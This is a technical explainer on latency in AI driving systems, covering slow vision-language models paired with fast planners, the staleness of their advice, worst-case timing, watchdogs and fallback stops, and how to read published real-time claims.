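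A network that receives the car's speed can learn to keep that speed, since most recorded driving is steady, and so brake too late. One that receives route points can learn to steer towards them even when they lie off the road. To counter these shortcuts, KE:SAI trained perception first, then added the speed in a second stage and the route points in a third. Even then, it removed each of the three route points 91 per cent of the time, which left about three-quarters of the examples with none.

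KE:SAI reports that the network drove better than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, and matched the best comparable models on six benchmarks. These results are good evidence that a language model isn't necessary for the kind of driving in these tests. They also cast doubt on the idea that Alpamayo drives well because of its size.

The result applies more narrowly than the ranking suggests. "Comparable" models are those trained only by imitating human drivers, which excludes Alpamayo 2 Edge, whose 48.9 per cent came from trial and error in simulation. The network's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own reconstructed scenes, an advantage over any model trained only on real footage. The network has no side or rear cameras, so a benchmark on which it does well can't depend much on traffic approaching from those directions. The 1,800 hours of ordinary driving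 contain few of the rare scenes for which developers add language models, and failures in those scenes would barely change an average over mostly routine ones.

The simulator adds its own uncertainty. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) lists KE:SAI as a co-host of the public AlpaSim competition. In October the organisers corrected a fault that had wrongly failed some cars for leaving their corridor, and they rescored every entry. Small differences in score also mean little. When its developers compared *SIMFORGE D1.5*, a smaller student model, with Alpamayo 1.5 and FlashDrive, they ran each model once through 94 scenes and found no clear difference between the three.

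The small network's most certain advantage is speed. At 16 bits each, its parameters take up 0.14 gigabytes, which Thor can read in half a millisecond. Reading them once per plan, at ten plans a second, would use about half a per cent of the chip's memory bandwidth and leave the rest free for a larger model.

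## Running a slow reasoning model beside a fast driving network

A small driving network leaves some memory bandwidth free, which a developer can use to run a VLM beside it. The driving network processes every new frame and produces the path. The VLM takes several frames' time to interpret one scene and passes its result to the driving network as advice. Since the driving network doesn't wait for the VLM, a long answer delays the advice but not braking. The advice can be a rough path, a vector of features, a short decision or a key-value cache.

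### A rough path or a vector of features

Researchers at Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto built an early system of this kind, DriveVLM-Dual (Tian, Gu and colleagues, *DriveVLM*, 2024). Its VLM lists the few objects most likely to affect the car, picks manoeuvres from 17 categories and writes a rough path as text. A conventional planner then refines that path at a higher rate. An optimisation-based planner starts its search from the rough path, while a neural planner takes it as an extra input. Either kind computes the final path from current data, so it can move away from a poor suggestion.

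The team ran the system on a production vehicle with two Orin-X chips, one for the fast network and one for the VLM. The VLM took 410 milliseconds on average, after the team limited it to under 4 billion parameters, cut its image tokens by 75 per cent and added speculative decoding.

On recorded drives from nuScenes, the VLM alone planned slightly worse than the fast network VAD alone, with an average path error of 0.40 metres against 0.37. Together they reached 0.31 metres, and the collision rate fell from VAD's 0.14 per cent to 0.10. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the combination also reached 0.31 metres when the researchers replaced VAD with a very simple type of network that plans from the car's own motion without camera images. A test on which such a network does equally well can't require much reaction to other road users.

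In 2024, Chen, Ding and colleagues, in *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving*, dropped the written output altogether. Their system, AsyncDriver, gives a 13-billion-parameter language model a map of the scene, the nearby road users and route instructions such as "turn right in 29.7 meters". The software takes the vector that the model computes for the last input token and feeds it into the layers of a fast planner. Each layer computes

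*g* · softmax(QKₕᵀ / √*C*) Vₕ + softmax(QKₛᵀ / √*C*) Vₛ,

where Q holds the planner's queries, Kₕ and Vₕ come from the advice, Kₛ and Vₛ come from the current scene, and *C* is the vector length. The gate *g* is a learned number that starts at zero. At the start of training the planner therefore drives as it did without advice, and the advice gains influence only if it reduces the error.

In 279 difficult simulated scenarios, AsyncDriver scored 65.0, compared with 62.1 for GameFormer, the planner it extends. A version with ordinary transformer layers in place of the language model scored 63.6, so about half of the gain was possible without a language model. Running the language model on every third frame cut the average computing time by nearly 40 per cent and lowered the score by about 1 per cent.

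AsyncDriver scored more than a point higher than GameFormer even when its language model ran only once every 149 frames, or about 15 seconds. Chen and colleagues conclude that high-level guidance stays useful for a long time. But a car at 50 km/h covers about 200 metres in 15 seconds, so guidance that stays useful that long probably concerns the route rather than any particular pedestrian.

### A decision or a cached state

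A short decision, such as "slow down", is the easiest advice for engineers to read and check, but the fast network may not follow it. *Senna-2* (2026) examined an earlier system, Senna, and found that the fast network's plans for accelerating, keeping speed and slowing down were hard to tell apart. Training the slow model and the fast network to agree improved a measure of consistency between decision and plan by 19.3 per cent.

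How the software merges the two outputs also affects how well the car drives. In simulated drives, *AdaDrive* (2025) scored 63.7 when it averaged the slow path with the fast one, 66.4 when it merged their features in equal parts, and 70.6 when a learned connector set the weights. Averaging can also steer the car between two safe routes, as in the earlier broken-down lorry example.

The slow model can pass the most information to the fast one as a cached state. In AutoMoT, from Huang and colleagues, a VLM with 4 billion parameters processes recent camera images and stores the keys and values of every layer. An action network with 1.6 billion parameters receives the current image and lidar data, and each of its layers attends to both its own keys and values and the stored ones. Reusing an existing cache cuts the time per plan from 117 milliseconds to 37, which allows 27 plans a second. An optional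 step that refines the path adds 26 milliseconds.

This saving comes from reusing the scene, not from skipping written reasoning. The 37 milliseconds exclude the VLM's time, but the VLM still has to run somewhere. If Alpamayo 1.5's backbone produced 16 tokens of advice once a second on Thor, its 16 passes would read 262 gigabytes, or 96 per cent of what the chip's memory can deliver in that second, and the fast network would have to compete for the rest. At 4 bits per parameter, the share would fall to 24 per cent. Tian and colleagues avoided this competition by giving the VLM its own chip.

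Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, tested driving with a cached state in the CARLA simulator. They froze a driving model with 7 billion parameters and added an action network with 337 million, which read the cache and the current image every 50 milliseconds. The large model added a new frame to the cache every fourth step. Each step took 32 milliseconds of model time on an RTX 3090 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

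The original agent acted on every second step and repeated its last command in between. It completed 37 per cent of the average route and had 3.2 collisions with other vehicles per kilometre. The new agent completed 94 per cent but had 11.2 collisions per kilometre. To separate the effect of speed from that of the new network, the researchers also ran the new network at the old rate. It completed 82 per cent, and its overall driving score was about the same (34.0, against 32.9 at the full rate). Acting more often cut red-light violations by a third, but the car still wasn't safe around traffic that the action network had not learned to handle.

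### How old the advice is

If a VLM takes *L* seconds to process a frame, its advice is *L* seconds old when it arrives. The fast network uses that advice until the next arrives *T* seconds later, when the old advice is *L* + *T* seconds old. If the VLM starts on a new frame as soon as it finishes the last, *T* equals *L* and the advice reaches an age of 2*L*. Alpamayo 1.5 takes 0.717 seconds, so a car at 50 km/h has moved about 10 metres since the frame was captured when the advice arrives, and about 20 metres just before new advice replaces it.

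| Design | Form of the advice | Age in use | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-Dual, running continuously | rough path | 0.4–0.8 s | 6–11 m |
| ETA | predicted features | 0.5 s | 7 m |
| AutoMoT, in its delay test | cached state | 1.0 s | 14 m |
| SWIFT | cached state | 1.0–1.9 s | 14–26 m |
| AsyncDriver, longest interval | vector of features | up to about 15 s | about 200 m |

Software can correct exactly for the part of this error caused by the car's own movement, which it measures. It shifts a rough path, or the position of a parked lorry, by the distance the car has covered since. The movement of other road users is harder to correct for. In 0.7 seconds, a pedestrian walks about a metre and a car crossing at 50 km/h travels about 10 metres, and either may change course. A traffic light may also have changed.

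Huang and colleagues tested the effect of outdated VLM output by giving AutoMoT's action network a cache that was 1.0 seconds old. The average path error rose only from 0.322 to 0.324 metres. But the error was still only 0.36 metres when they replaced the trained VLM with an untrained one and trained the whole model from scratch. Because the VLM's prior knowledge reduces the error by only about 4 centimetres on this test, the test is a poor measure of how much delaying the VLM matters.

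### Predicting ahead

*ETA* (Hamdan, Sima and colleagues, 2025), a system built for simulated driving, corrects for delay by forecasting. A large image encoder processes a frame from 0.5 seconds ago. A forecasting network then uses the result, the car's speed, its target points and its planned action to predict what the large encoder would compute for the current frame. During training, the researchers compared this prediction with the encoder's actual output for that frame. A small encoder processes the current frame to capture what the forecast could not include, such as a pedestrian who has just appeared. The large encoder produces no text, so the experiment isolates the effect of delay on a large vision model.

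| Version | Latency | Driving score | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large encoder on the current frame | 102 ms | 74.3 | 66.7 |
| ETA: forecast plus small encoder | 50 ms | 69.5 | 60.1 |
| Small encoder only | 50 ms | 61.3 | 47.1 |
| ETA without training the forecast | 50 ms | 54.9 | 41.2 |
| Forecast only, no small encoder | 31 ms | 42.5 | 16.4 |

Old features helped only when the network had been trained to update them. Without that training, the car drove worse than with the small encoder alone. The last row shows the risk of relying on the slow model for sudden events. In one test, the car ahead braked hard, and the version without the small encoder crashed into it.

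The forecast could still improve. When the researchers trained and tested the network with the large encoder's real results for the current frame, the driving score rose to 74.1, almost the same as with the large encoder alone. They ran most of these variants only once, so small differences between them mean little, but the gaps here are mostly large.

*SWIFT* sets out how far ahead a slow model has to predict. Its slow part is a video model with 2 billion parameters rather than a VLM, but the arithmetic is the same for both:

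prediction span ≥ update interval + computing time.

In closed-loop tests, SWIFT started an update every second, and each took 0.94 seconds. Its training span of 2.0 seconds just covers the update interval plus the computing time, which total 1.94 seconds. The computing time must also not exceed the update interval, or updates queue up and the advice gets steadily older.

### Time-stamping advice and letting it expire

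A fast network can compensate better for old advice if it receives the advice's age as an input. SWIFT does this through the position numbers that transformers attach to their tokens. The cached tokens keep the positions they had when the video model processed them, and the software shifts the positions of the current images forward by the time that has passed since then. Attention can therefore treat a cache that is 1.9 seconds old differently from one that is 1.0 seconds old.

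The driving network also has to be trained on guidance of different ages. In their CARLA experiment, Li, Gong and colleagues hid a random number of the latest frames from the cache in each training example. This lowered the average error in the planned points to 0.031 metres, from 0.037 metres for a network always trained on a fresh cache.

The system can also discard advice once it is older than any the fast network was trained on, provided that the network has also learned to drive without advice. Otherwise, if the network was trained with caches up to 2 seconds old and the VLM stalls for 3, the network receives an input unlike any in its training. *ASSCG* (2026), which builds on AsyncDriver, uses a gate to decide at each frame whether the planner reuses the stored advice, requests new advice from the language model, or ignores the advice entirely.

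Some advice should expire when an event occurs rather than after a fixed time. A warning about a burning vehicle stays true for minutes, but "the light is green" can become false instantly. Li, Gong and colleagues discard and rebuild the whole cache when the driving instruction changes. A developer could do the same when the fast network detects a new traffic-light colour.

### Two-speed systems on the road

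Waymo uses two encoders in its robotaxis. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, their meaning and learned vectors. The driving VLM, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare and complex scenes from camera data. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do, draws a detailed map and generates the car's path. Because Waymo trains all the parts together, the VLM can learn to produce signals the decoder can use, which should reduce the mismatch between advice and plan that *Senna-2* measured. Waymo's account doesn't specify how often the VLM runs or how old its signal may become, so outsiders can't repeat the distance calculation above for its cars.

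On 23 October 2024, Li Auto released a fast end-to-end network with a slower VLM beside it to owners of five models with its AD Max driving package, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto rolls out ‘end-to-end + VLM’ smart driving system via OTA* (2024). The company expected the fast network to handle about 95 per cent of everyday driving and the VLM the other 5, as KrASIA's *Li Auto advances in self-driving tech* reports. These are the company's own round numbers, not measurements of how often the VLM changed the car's path.

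Less than a year later, Li Auto, which had helped to invent the two-part design and sold it to customers, moved to a VLA, a type of model that combines language and driving. 42how's *LI Auto i8 Launches* (2025) reports that the company introduced the VLA in its i8 model and planned to send it to all AD Max owners in August 2025, on both Orin-X and Thor-U chips. A second version began reaching nearly a million cars on 10 September 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026). This is some evidence for single models, but a VLA can still have parts that run at different speeds, as AutoMoT does.

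Mobileye keeps its slow and fast parts further apart. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a slow vision-language model that outputs no path, only structured guidance about the meaning of the scene. Schwiger's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Amnon Shashua, the chief executive, told investors that this guidance changes the driving policy. The car might avoid overtaking or yield more readily, while the fast layer keeps computing paths dozens of times a second. Shashua said the slow layer could in principle even run in the cloud, because it isn't critical to safety.

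### Two parts or one model

The main argument for splitting the system in two is that only the fast part has to meet the tight deadline. On hardware as fast as an RTX 5090, an action network like AutoMoT's could finish well within the 0.14 seconds available at 50 km/h, however long the VLM takes. The slow model can therefore be larger than the deadline would otherwise allow. AdaDrive's driving score rose from 70.6 to 75.9 when its developers replaced a 1.1-billion-parameter language model with a 7-billion-parameter one.

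Keeping the parts separate also lets developers preserve the VLM's general knowledge. When Huang and colleagues trained AutoMoT's VLM further on driving questions, its accuracy on a test of counting objects in everyday photographs fell from 81 to 52 per cent. This loss matters because general knowledge is the reason for putting a VLM in a car. However, the researchers used only two driving datasets, and gentler training might do less damage.

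Separate parts are also easier to test. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single model makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale".

Tesla and Wayve argue for a single network because it is simpler, and because simple designs have often won in AI when given more data and computing power. Huang and colleagues, who favour a shared design, add that a VLM and a separate planner learn to represent the world differently, so information is lost between them. As a result, the VLM may decide to stop while the fast network's path continues, and developers must decide in advance which takes priority. If the fast network does, the VLM's advice is useless in the scenes for which developers added it. If the VLM does, its latency and its mistakes about where objects are become safety problems.

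The critics' other objection is that some scenes need general knowledge immediately. Suppose a police officer steps out from behind a van and signals the car to stop. A VLM that takes 0.41 seconds per frame may have just started on an earlier frame, so its advice can arrive 0.82 seconds after the officer appears. If the car waits for that advice, and the fast network takes another 0.1 seconds and the brakes 0.17, it needs about 29 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If the officer is 20 metres away, the fast network has to brake without the VLM's help.

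In that example the fast network will probably brake anyway, because a person is in the way. Mobileye's division of work relies on this: the fast layer avoids the officer, and the slow one interprets the gesture. The division is riskier when the officer stands at the roadside and waves crossing traffic into the car's path. The lane looks clear, and safety depends on the fast network detecting the other cars in time. Calling the slow layer "not safety-critical" is therefore reasonable for most scenes but not as a general rule.

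A single model also has a delay, since it has to process the whole scene before it can act. Alpamayo 2 Edge, at 160 to 190 milliseconds per frame on Thor, would respond to the officer much sooner than a VLM that takes 410 milliseconds, but later than a small network that needs only a few tens of milliseconds. Wayve says its network includes a "safety expert sub-system", which Understanding AI compares to Waymo's fast encoder. Published designs are converging on networks whose parts are trained together but run at different speeds. As single models get faster, fewer scenes will need a separate fast part, but a larger VLM that takes a second per frame will still have knowledge that the faster model lacks.

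## Guaranteeing an answer before the deadline

A fast network that runs alongside a slow model still has to meet a deadline on every frame. A hazard can appear during the slowest frame as easily as during a typical one, so the longest time the software can take matters more than the average. In Pony.ai's road tests, hazards and slow frames often coincided.

Engineers who look only at average latency can also work on the wrong part of the software. Zhao and colleagues ranked the main parts of Pony.ai's lidar software by average, tail and maximum latency, and the rankings differed. The part that maps which areas around the car are occupied had a low average but a high maximum, so a team using only averages would have overlooked it.

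Driving can worsen abruptly as answers get later. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports simulated drives in which researchers delayed driving networks' answers by a fixed amount on every frame. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the cars completed at least 92 per cent of their routes. With 200 milliseconds, they completed at most 8 per cent, and collision rates reached 83 to 100 per cent. A single late frame would do less harm, but a long run of late frames could have much the same effect.

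### Worst-case time and the fault-tolerant interval

The worst-case execution time of a program is the longest it can take on a given computer, for any input it may receive. Engineers can calculate it if the amount of work never depends on the input. Que, Liu and Yao (2026), in *FALCON*, built a camera perception system on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. They write its worst-case time as

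*T*host + Σ *C*ₛ/*f*ₛ + *T*transfer,

where *C*ₛ is the number of clock cycles that stage *s* needs, *f*ₛ is its clock rate, and the other two terms cover the main processor and the movement of data. One stage, which projects image features onto a grid over the ground, needs about 930,000 cycles at 200 million cycles per second. Its computation takes 4.7 milliseconds whatever the scene contains.

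The time available for dealing with a failure has its own name in ISO 26262, the main standard for failures in a car's electrical and electronic systems. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), the fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event. A safety mechanism has to do its work within it:

detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval.

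When a function in a car fails, switching it off is often enough. eeNews Europe gives the example of anti-lock braking, which a car can do without as long as the brakes still work. A planner, like the brakes, has to keep working, because a moving car always needs a path.

Suppose the planner freezes just as an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The software has the 0.28 seconds calculated earlier to detect the freeze and order the stop. At ten plans a second, it must react by the second missing plan, because waiting for a third would take 0.3 seconds.

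Real intervals are harder to determine. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify the interval and divide it, but gives very little guidance on how to do so. Engineers can usually record when a fault begins, but they rely on judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins, so two teams could derive different intervals for the same car.

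An answer can also be late without any fault in the system. A computer working as designed may have too much to process at a crowded junction, which Zhao and colleagues class as a problem of "nominal" rather than functional safety. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this general kind, where a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation.

Two other standards leave the time limit to the developer. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), known as UL 4600, requires a safety case built from explicit claims, but UL states that the standard sets no performance criteria or pass/fail limits. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, has clauses on deriving safety requirements for AI systems and on safety measures during operation. None of its headings mentions timing, so a developer would have to include latency in the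 requirements it derives.

### What makes the time vary

*Robust DNN Partitioning and Resource Allocation Under Uncertain Inference Time* (2025) cites earlier work that examined six influences on how long driving networks take to run: the data, input and output, the model, the runtime software, the hardware and the perception system as a whole. In a model that reasons in words, running time also varies with the length of the text. Que and colleagues measured several other causes of variation by comparing the slowest frame in each test with the median.

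| Source of variation | System tested | Slowest frame as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Work that depends on the scene | SparseOcc, a 3D perception network | 2.75 |
| The same amount of work for every scene | OPUS, a similar network | 1.11 |
| Nothing else running on the graphics chip | RTX PRO 6000 | 1.07 |
| Another program on the graphics chip | RTX PRO 6000 | 2.13 |
| Power settings, heat and repeated runs | Jetson Orin NX | 1.1 to 4.4 |
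| Main processor busy with other work | FPGA board | 1.78 |

A developer can't always predict from the traffic which frames will be slow. Unlike the latency of Pony.ai's lidar software, SparseOcc's latency was unrelated to the number of objects or the amount of occupied space.

The usual remedies can also make delays worse. When Que and colleagues gave their program real-time priority on the main processor, the slowest frame's time rose to between 3.6 and 4.1 times the median. This is probably because the program constantly checks for results and at that priority can crowd out system tasks it depends on. Reserving processor cores for the program instead brought the ratio down to 1.08, even with other programs running.

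Graphics chips have a similar weakness, because the main processor normally launches each run. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) describes moving the loop that launches the runs onto the graphics chip. This cut the variation in finishing time by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 for three image networks and removed the long delays caused by other work on the main processor. Competition for memory remained, and in a car this includes competition from any other model running on the same chip.

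### Capping the work

Engineers can remove much of this variation by fixing or capping the amount of work for every frame. They can set the number of images, image tokens, flow-matching steps and candidate paths in advance. To limit the work spent on objects, they can use a network with a fixed number of queries, or process only the most urgent objects up to a set number. They can also run the chip at a clock speed it can sustain on a hot day, and reserve part of it for driving.

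The reasoning text needs a token limit too. If 60 milliseconds remain for it and each token takes 3.7 milliseconds, the minimum on Thor for a 2-billion-parameter backbone at 4 bits, the limit is 16 tokens. If each token takes a fifth to a third longer than the minimum, as in the earlier measurements on Thor, the limit falls to 12 or 13.

Speculative decoding makes the average time per token a poor basis for the cap. On the workstation card, Li and colleagues measured up to 327 tokens per second, or 3.1 milliseconds each. At that speed, 19 tokens would fit in 60 milliseconds. But each round of drafting and checking took about 15 milliseconds or slightly more, so only three tokens would fit if the main model rejected every draft. The software would need to switch to ordinary decoding when drafts keep failing.

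A token cap can also cut off the most important part of the output. Alpamayo 1.5's texts average about 16 tokens, so a limit of 16 would truncate many of them. *Fewer Tokens, More Answers* (2026) describes "token exhaustion", in which a model uses up its tokens on preliminary narration and stops before it has written the answer. Developers could train the model to write its decision first, but then the reasons it writes afterward could not influence that decision.

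Limiting the length of a model's reasoning helps it answer before the deadline. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes a driving model that replaces sentences of reasoning with two to six tokens, each standing for a driving intention. At 3.7 milliseconds per token, six tokens take about 22 milliseconds. The model in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) limits its reasoning by exploring a fixed number of possible futures, two by default.

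An attacker can also craft inputs that make a model compute for longer, so the caps have to hold for any input, including those not in the test data.

### Adjusting the cap while driving

A cap strict enough for the worst conditions wastes computing time in good ones. Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SlackDrive*, therefore choose the amount of work before each frame. They prepare several versions of a model that process different numbers of image tokens, and measure the normal running time and driving quality of each. Before every frame, the software picks the best version for which

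*L* × (μ + κσ) ≤ time limit,

where *L* is the version's normal running time, μ its recent slowdown, σ the recent variation in that slowdown and κ a safety margin. If a 100-millisecond version has lately taken 1.2 times as long as normal, with a variation of 0.1 and a margin of 2, the software predicts 140 milliseconds. With a limit of 130, it would pick a smaller version.

Pei and colleagues tested this on NAVSIM with a fluctuating load on the chip and gave late answers a score of zero. At a limit of 180 milliseconds, the method scored 83.3, compared with 81.1 for the best fixed version. The full model scored zero because it never finished in time. Always choosing a very small version would be a poor alternative, because the version with 135 image tokens collided in 1,052 scenes where the one with 432 did not.

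The method makes good use of spare time but cannot guarantee that every frame meets its deadline. It kept violations below 1 per cent for limits of 130 milliseconds or more, but at ten frames a second, even half a per cent means a late frame about every 20 seconds. When slowdowns came as sudden, unrelated spikes, it did worse than a fixed version because it could not predict the next delay from recent frames.

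### Measuring the slowest frames

Even when every frame requires the same amount of computation, engineers have to measure how long the slowest frames take. At ten frames a second, a delay that affects one frame in 10,000 occurs about every 17 minutes on average. A test of 2,000 frames lasts just over three minutes and has less than a one-in-five chance of including such a delay. Across a fleet of 1,000 cars, it would happen about once a second.

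Que and colleagues ran much longer tests, repeating a fixed image-recognition task on their FPGA board. The task took 95.5 milliseconds on a typical frame, just under their limit of 100. In three runs of 100,000 frames, between 0.027 and 0.152 per cent of frames missed the limit, and the slowest frames took 124, 133 and 169 milliseconds. A frame was late about every six minutes in the best run and about every minute in the worst, although the researchers had changed nothing between the runs. In another run, which followed other activity on the main processor, 0.671 per cent of frames were late. Engineers should therefore time the software after hours of use as well as after a fresh start.

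The number of consecutive late frames also matters. Pony.ai's lidar software exceeded its 100-millisecond interval either a few times by accident or for more than 100 frames in a row, which is over ten seconds at ten frames a second. A calculation that treats late frames as independent events would make such a run seem practically impossible.

Engineers can summarise the timing measurements as a probabilistic worst-case time, a limit that the software exceeds with at most a stated probability. They choose that probability to match the failure rate that the safety case allows. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, warn against treating all variation in running time as random. If a crowded junction always doubles the work, the software will be slow every time the car is there, even if such junctions are rare.

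### What the car does when an answer is late

When a new plan is late, the car can keep following the last one that passed its safety checks. This is safe only if every plan ends with the car stopped in space the software has checked. Planned paths often end with the car still moving, so developers have to add the stop.

For example, a car at 50 km/h might accept a plan to continue at that speed for 0.2 seconds and then brake at 3 m/s², which brings it to a stop after about 35 metres. Normally a new plan replaces this one after 0.1 seconds, before the braking starts. If one plan is late, the car continues at the same speed and passengers notice nothing. If the next is late too, the car begins to brake gently. Because the stop is already part of the plan, the car has a path to follow even if the planner never produces another plan.

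An old plan accounts only for what the software had detected when it checked the plan. Que and colleagues measured how much stale information degrades perception. They added a watchdog timer to their FPGA system. When a result is late, the watchdog publishes the previous map of occupied space, shifted to allow for the car's movement and marked as out of date. In three more runs of 100,000 frames, every frame had an output no later than 10.2 milliseconds after the deadline.

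The network detected 14.8 per cent of the space that pedestrians occupied with an up-to-date map, 11.6 per cent with a map half a second old, and 8.1 per cent with one a second old. The researchers acknowledge that even 14.8 per cent is far too low for braking, and their complete perception system took about 1.3 seconds per frame. The experiment therefore supports using the watchdog but not the network it protects. A pedestrian who first appears during the late frame is missing from the old map, so the car also needs a separate way to brake for new obstacles, such as PerceptIn's direct link from radar and sonar.

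If answers keep arriving late, a simpler system has to take over. Yano and Azumi describe Autoware's minimal-risk manoeuvre, an emergency stop. During the stop, the car estimates its position from its own motion. Autoware keeps duplicates of parts of the software for this stop on the same computer and on a second one. Yano and Azumi argue that the stop needs the highest priority of any task, because the car depends on it when the normal functions are failing.

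Software should not order an emergency stop at the first late frame, because even one late frame in 10,000 would make the car brake hard about every 17 minutes and risk being hit from behind. But waiting too long uses up the fault-tolerant interval. The software can gain time by checking progress during the computation. If prefill finishes 20 milliseconds late, for example, it can skip the reasoning and generate the path directly. Yano and Azumi note that warning too early causes needless switches, while warning too late leaves no time to react safely.

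Advice from a slow model needs similar rules. In *Steins;Gate Drive*, Qiu and Schotten (2026) attach conditions to each of a language model's choices that specify when the choice is valid, when the car must abandon it, and what to do instead. If the model's next choice is late, the fast part of the system can check whether the old one still applies.

### Checking the path independently

A path that arrives on time may still be dangerous, so developers also check each one before the car follows it. Waymo does this with a separate onboard validation layer. Its driving model produces a path along with structured information, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, and Waymo says this makes it possible to check safety while the car is driving. Software can test a path against a list of objects much more easily than against a network's internal vectors.

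A simple check of this kind tests whether, at each point on the path, the car would overlap any object's predicted position, leave the road, or exceed its braking and steering limits. For a path of 64 points and up to 200 objects, the overlap test needs at most 12,800 comparisons. Because the work is small and has a fixed upper limit, engineers can bound the check's running time far more easily than that of the model that produced the path. If the path fails, the car can treat it as a late answer and follow the last plan that passed.

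If the check relies on the driving model's detections and the model misses a pedestrian, the check will approve a path through her. Waymo's account omits what information the validation layer uses, how long it takes and how often it rejects a path. Zhao and colleagues report that self-driving systems commonly use radar or sonar as a backup to verify the planner's conclusions. Such a backup can detect an obstacle that the cameras and the main model both missed.

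### If nobody can prove the worst case

Even a long test may miss a graphics chip's longest running time. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* explains that caches, pipelines and layers of memory make running times highly variable, often with a few very long delays, so it is difficult to find an upper limit that always holds and is close to the actual maximum. Even the longest measured time plus a safety margin can be too low. In Que and colleagues' tests, an otherwise idle RTX 4090 took 2.75 times its median time on the slowest of 100,000 frames. On an L4, a data-centre chip in a shared cluster, the slowest frame took 23.6 times the median.

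This objection is correct about the large model, but the safety guarantee can depend instead on the watchdog, the stored plan and the emergency stop, which are simple enough for engineers to time separately. If the model takes ten seconds or never finishes, the watchdog still acts and the car stops.

That holds only if the model can't slow the fallback down. The projection stage on Que and colleagues' FPGA needs 4.7 milliseconds of computation, but with data transfers it typically took 52.5 milliseconds, and up to 88.7 when they overloaded the memory in a test. Their watchdog runs on the main processor, which is why its output could be 10.2 milliseconds late. They suggest building a timer into the chip's circuits but have not done so. A fallback on a separate computer with its own memory, like Autoware's second copy, avoids much of this interference.

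Engineers also have to prove that the whole sequence, from detecting the late answer to completing the stop, fits into the available time. Yano and Azumi report that existing methods analyse each step separately, and that no combination of current tools can yet fully guarantee the safety of a complete driving system.

Even with the fallback, developers need a model that is almost always on time. One late frame in 10,000 is harmless if the stored plan covers it, but 100 late frames in a row would stop the car in traffic, where another driver may hit it.

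## Testing a real-time claim

Developers often mean different things when they say that a driving model "runs in real time". NVIDIA uses the phrase for a model that takes 99 milliseconds per plan, because it considers 100 milliseconds the usual limit for driving. The robot benchmark by Xu and colleagues has a looser standard, which a model that takes 405 milliseconds also meets. An engineer choosing a model for a car needs a latency figure that includes everything the car has to wait for, and a driving test in which traffic keeps moving while the model computes.

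### What to ask about a latency figure

A latency figure is hard to interpret without the answers to six questions:

- Which processor ran the model?
- How many parameters does the model have, and how many bits does each take up?
- How many candidate paths did it produce per plan?
- Is the figure an average, or does it describe the slowest frames?
- Did the clock run from the camera image to the finished path, or only while the network was computing?
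- Was other driving software running on the same computer?

Hardware and the number of paths can together change latency several times over. The FlashDrive version of Alpamayo 1.5 takes 151 milliseconds for one path on a workstation card and 944 on Thor, where six paths take 1,523 milliseconds.

A system can appear faster or slower depending on whether its developer reports median or mean latency. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes software that skips the driving model on some steps and reuses its earlier results. The software cut AutoMoT's median latency by 37 per cent, from 171 to 107 milliseconds, but raised the mean by 12 per cent, from 139 to 155, because some steps still needed a slow update. The 90th percentile, which matters more for a deadline, also rose.

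Many published timings cover only the network. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) measures time from when the input is already in the graphics chip's memory, so its figure leaves out preparing the images and moving them there. That is a fair way to compare two networks, but a car also has to wait for those steps.

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, measured how much difference this makes in a full-size car with a workstation graphics card, the RTX A6000. The models they tested included DriveVA, which has 5 billion parameters.

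| What the clock covered | Median time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Network only, on an idle card in the laboratory | 0.95 s | 13 m |
| Network only, in the car | 1.03 s | 14 m |
| Newest camera frame to finished plan, in the car | 1.50 s | 21 m |
| Age of the image behind the plan the car was following | 2.26 s | 31 m |

Preparing the images, publishing the plan and similar work added about 0.46 seconds, more than three times the 0.14 seconds available for a whole frame in the 50 km/h example. The time in the last row is even longer because the car follows each plan until the next one is ready.

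The researchers set a deadline of 1.2 seconds for the 95th-percentile time from camera to plan in their slow-moving car. Five of the six models they measured in the car met the deadline on network time alone, but only three met it on the full time. Network time alone can therefore show that a model is too slow, but not that it is fast enough.

### 99, 704 and 160 to 190 milliseconds

Three published figures for NVIDIA's Alpamayo models seem to conflict. The table applies the six questions to them.

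| | Alpamayo-R1, timed by NVIDIA | Alpamayo 1, timed by Li and colleagues | Alpamayo 2 Edge, timed by NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 99 ms | 704 ms | 160–190 ms |
| Processor | RTX PRO 6000 | RTX PRO 6000 | Thor |
| Parameters | unknown | about 10 billion | about 2.7 billion |
| Paths per plan | unknown | one | unknown |
| Average or slowest frames | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| What the clock covered | network only | network only | camera image to path |
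| Other software running | unknown | unknown | unknown |

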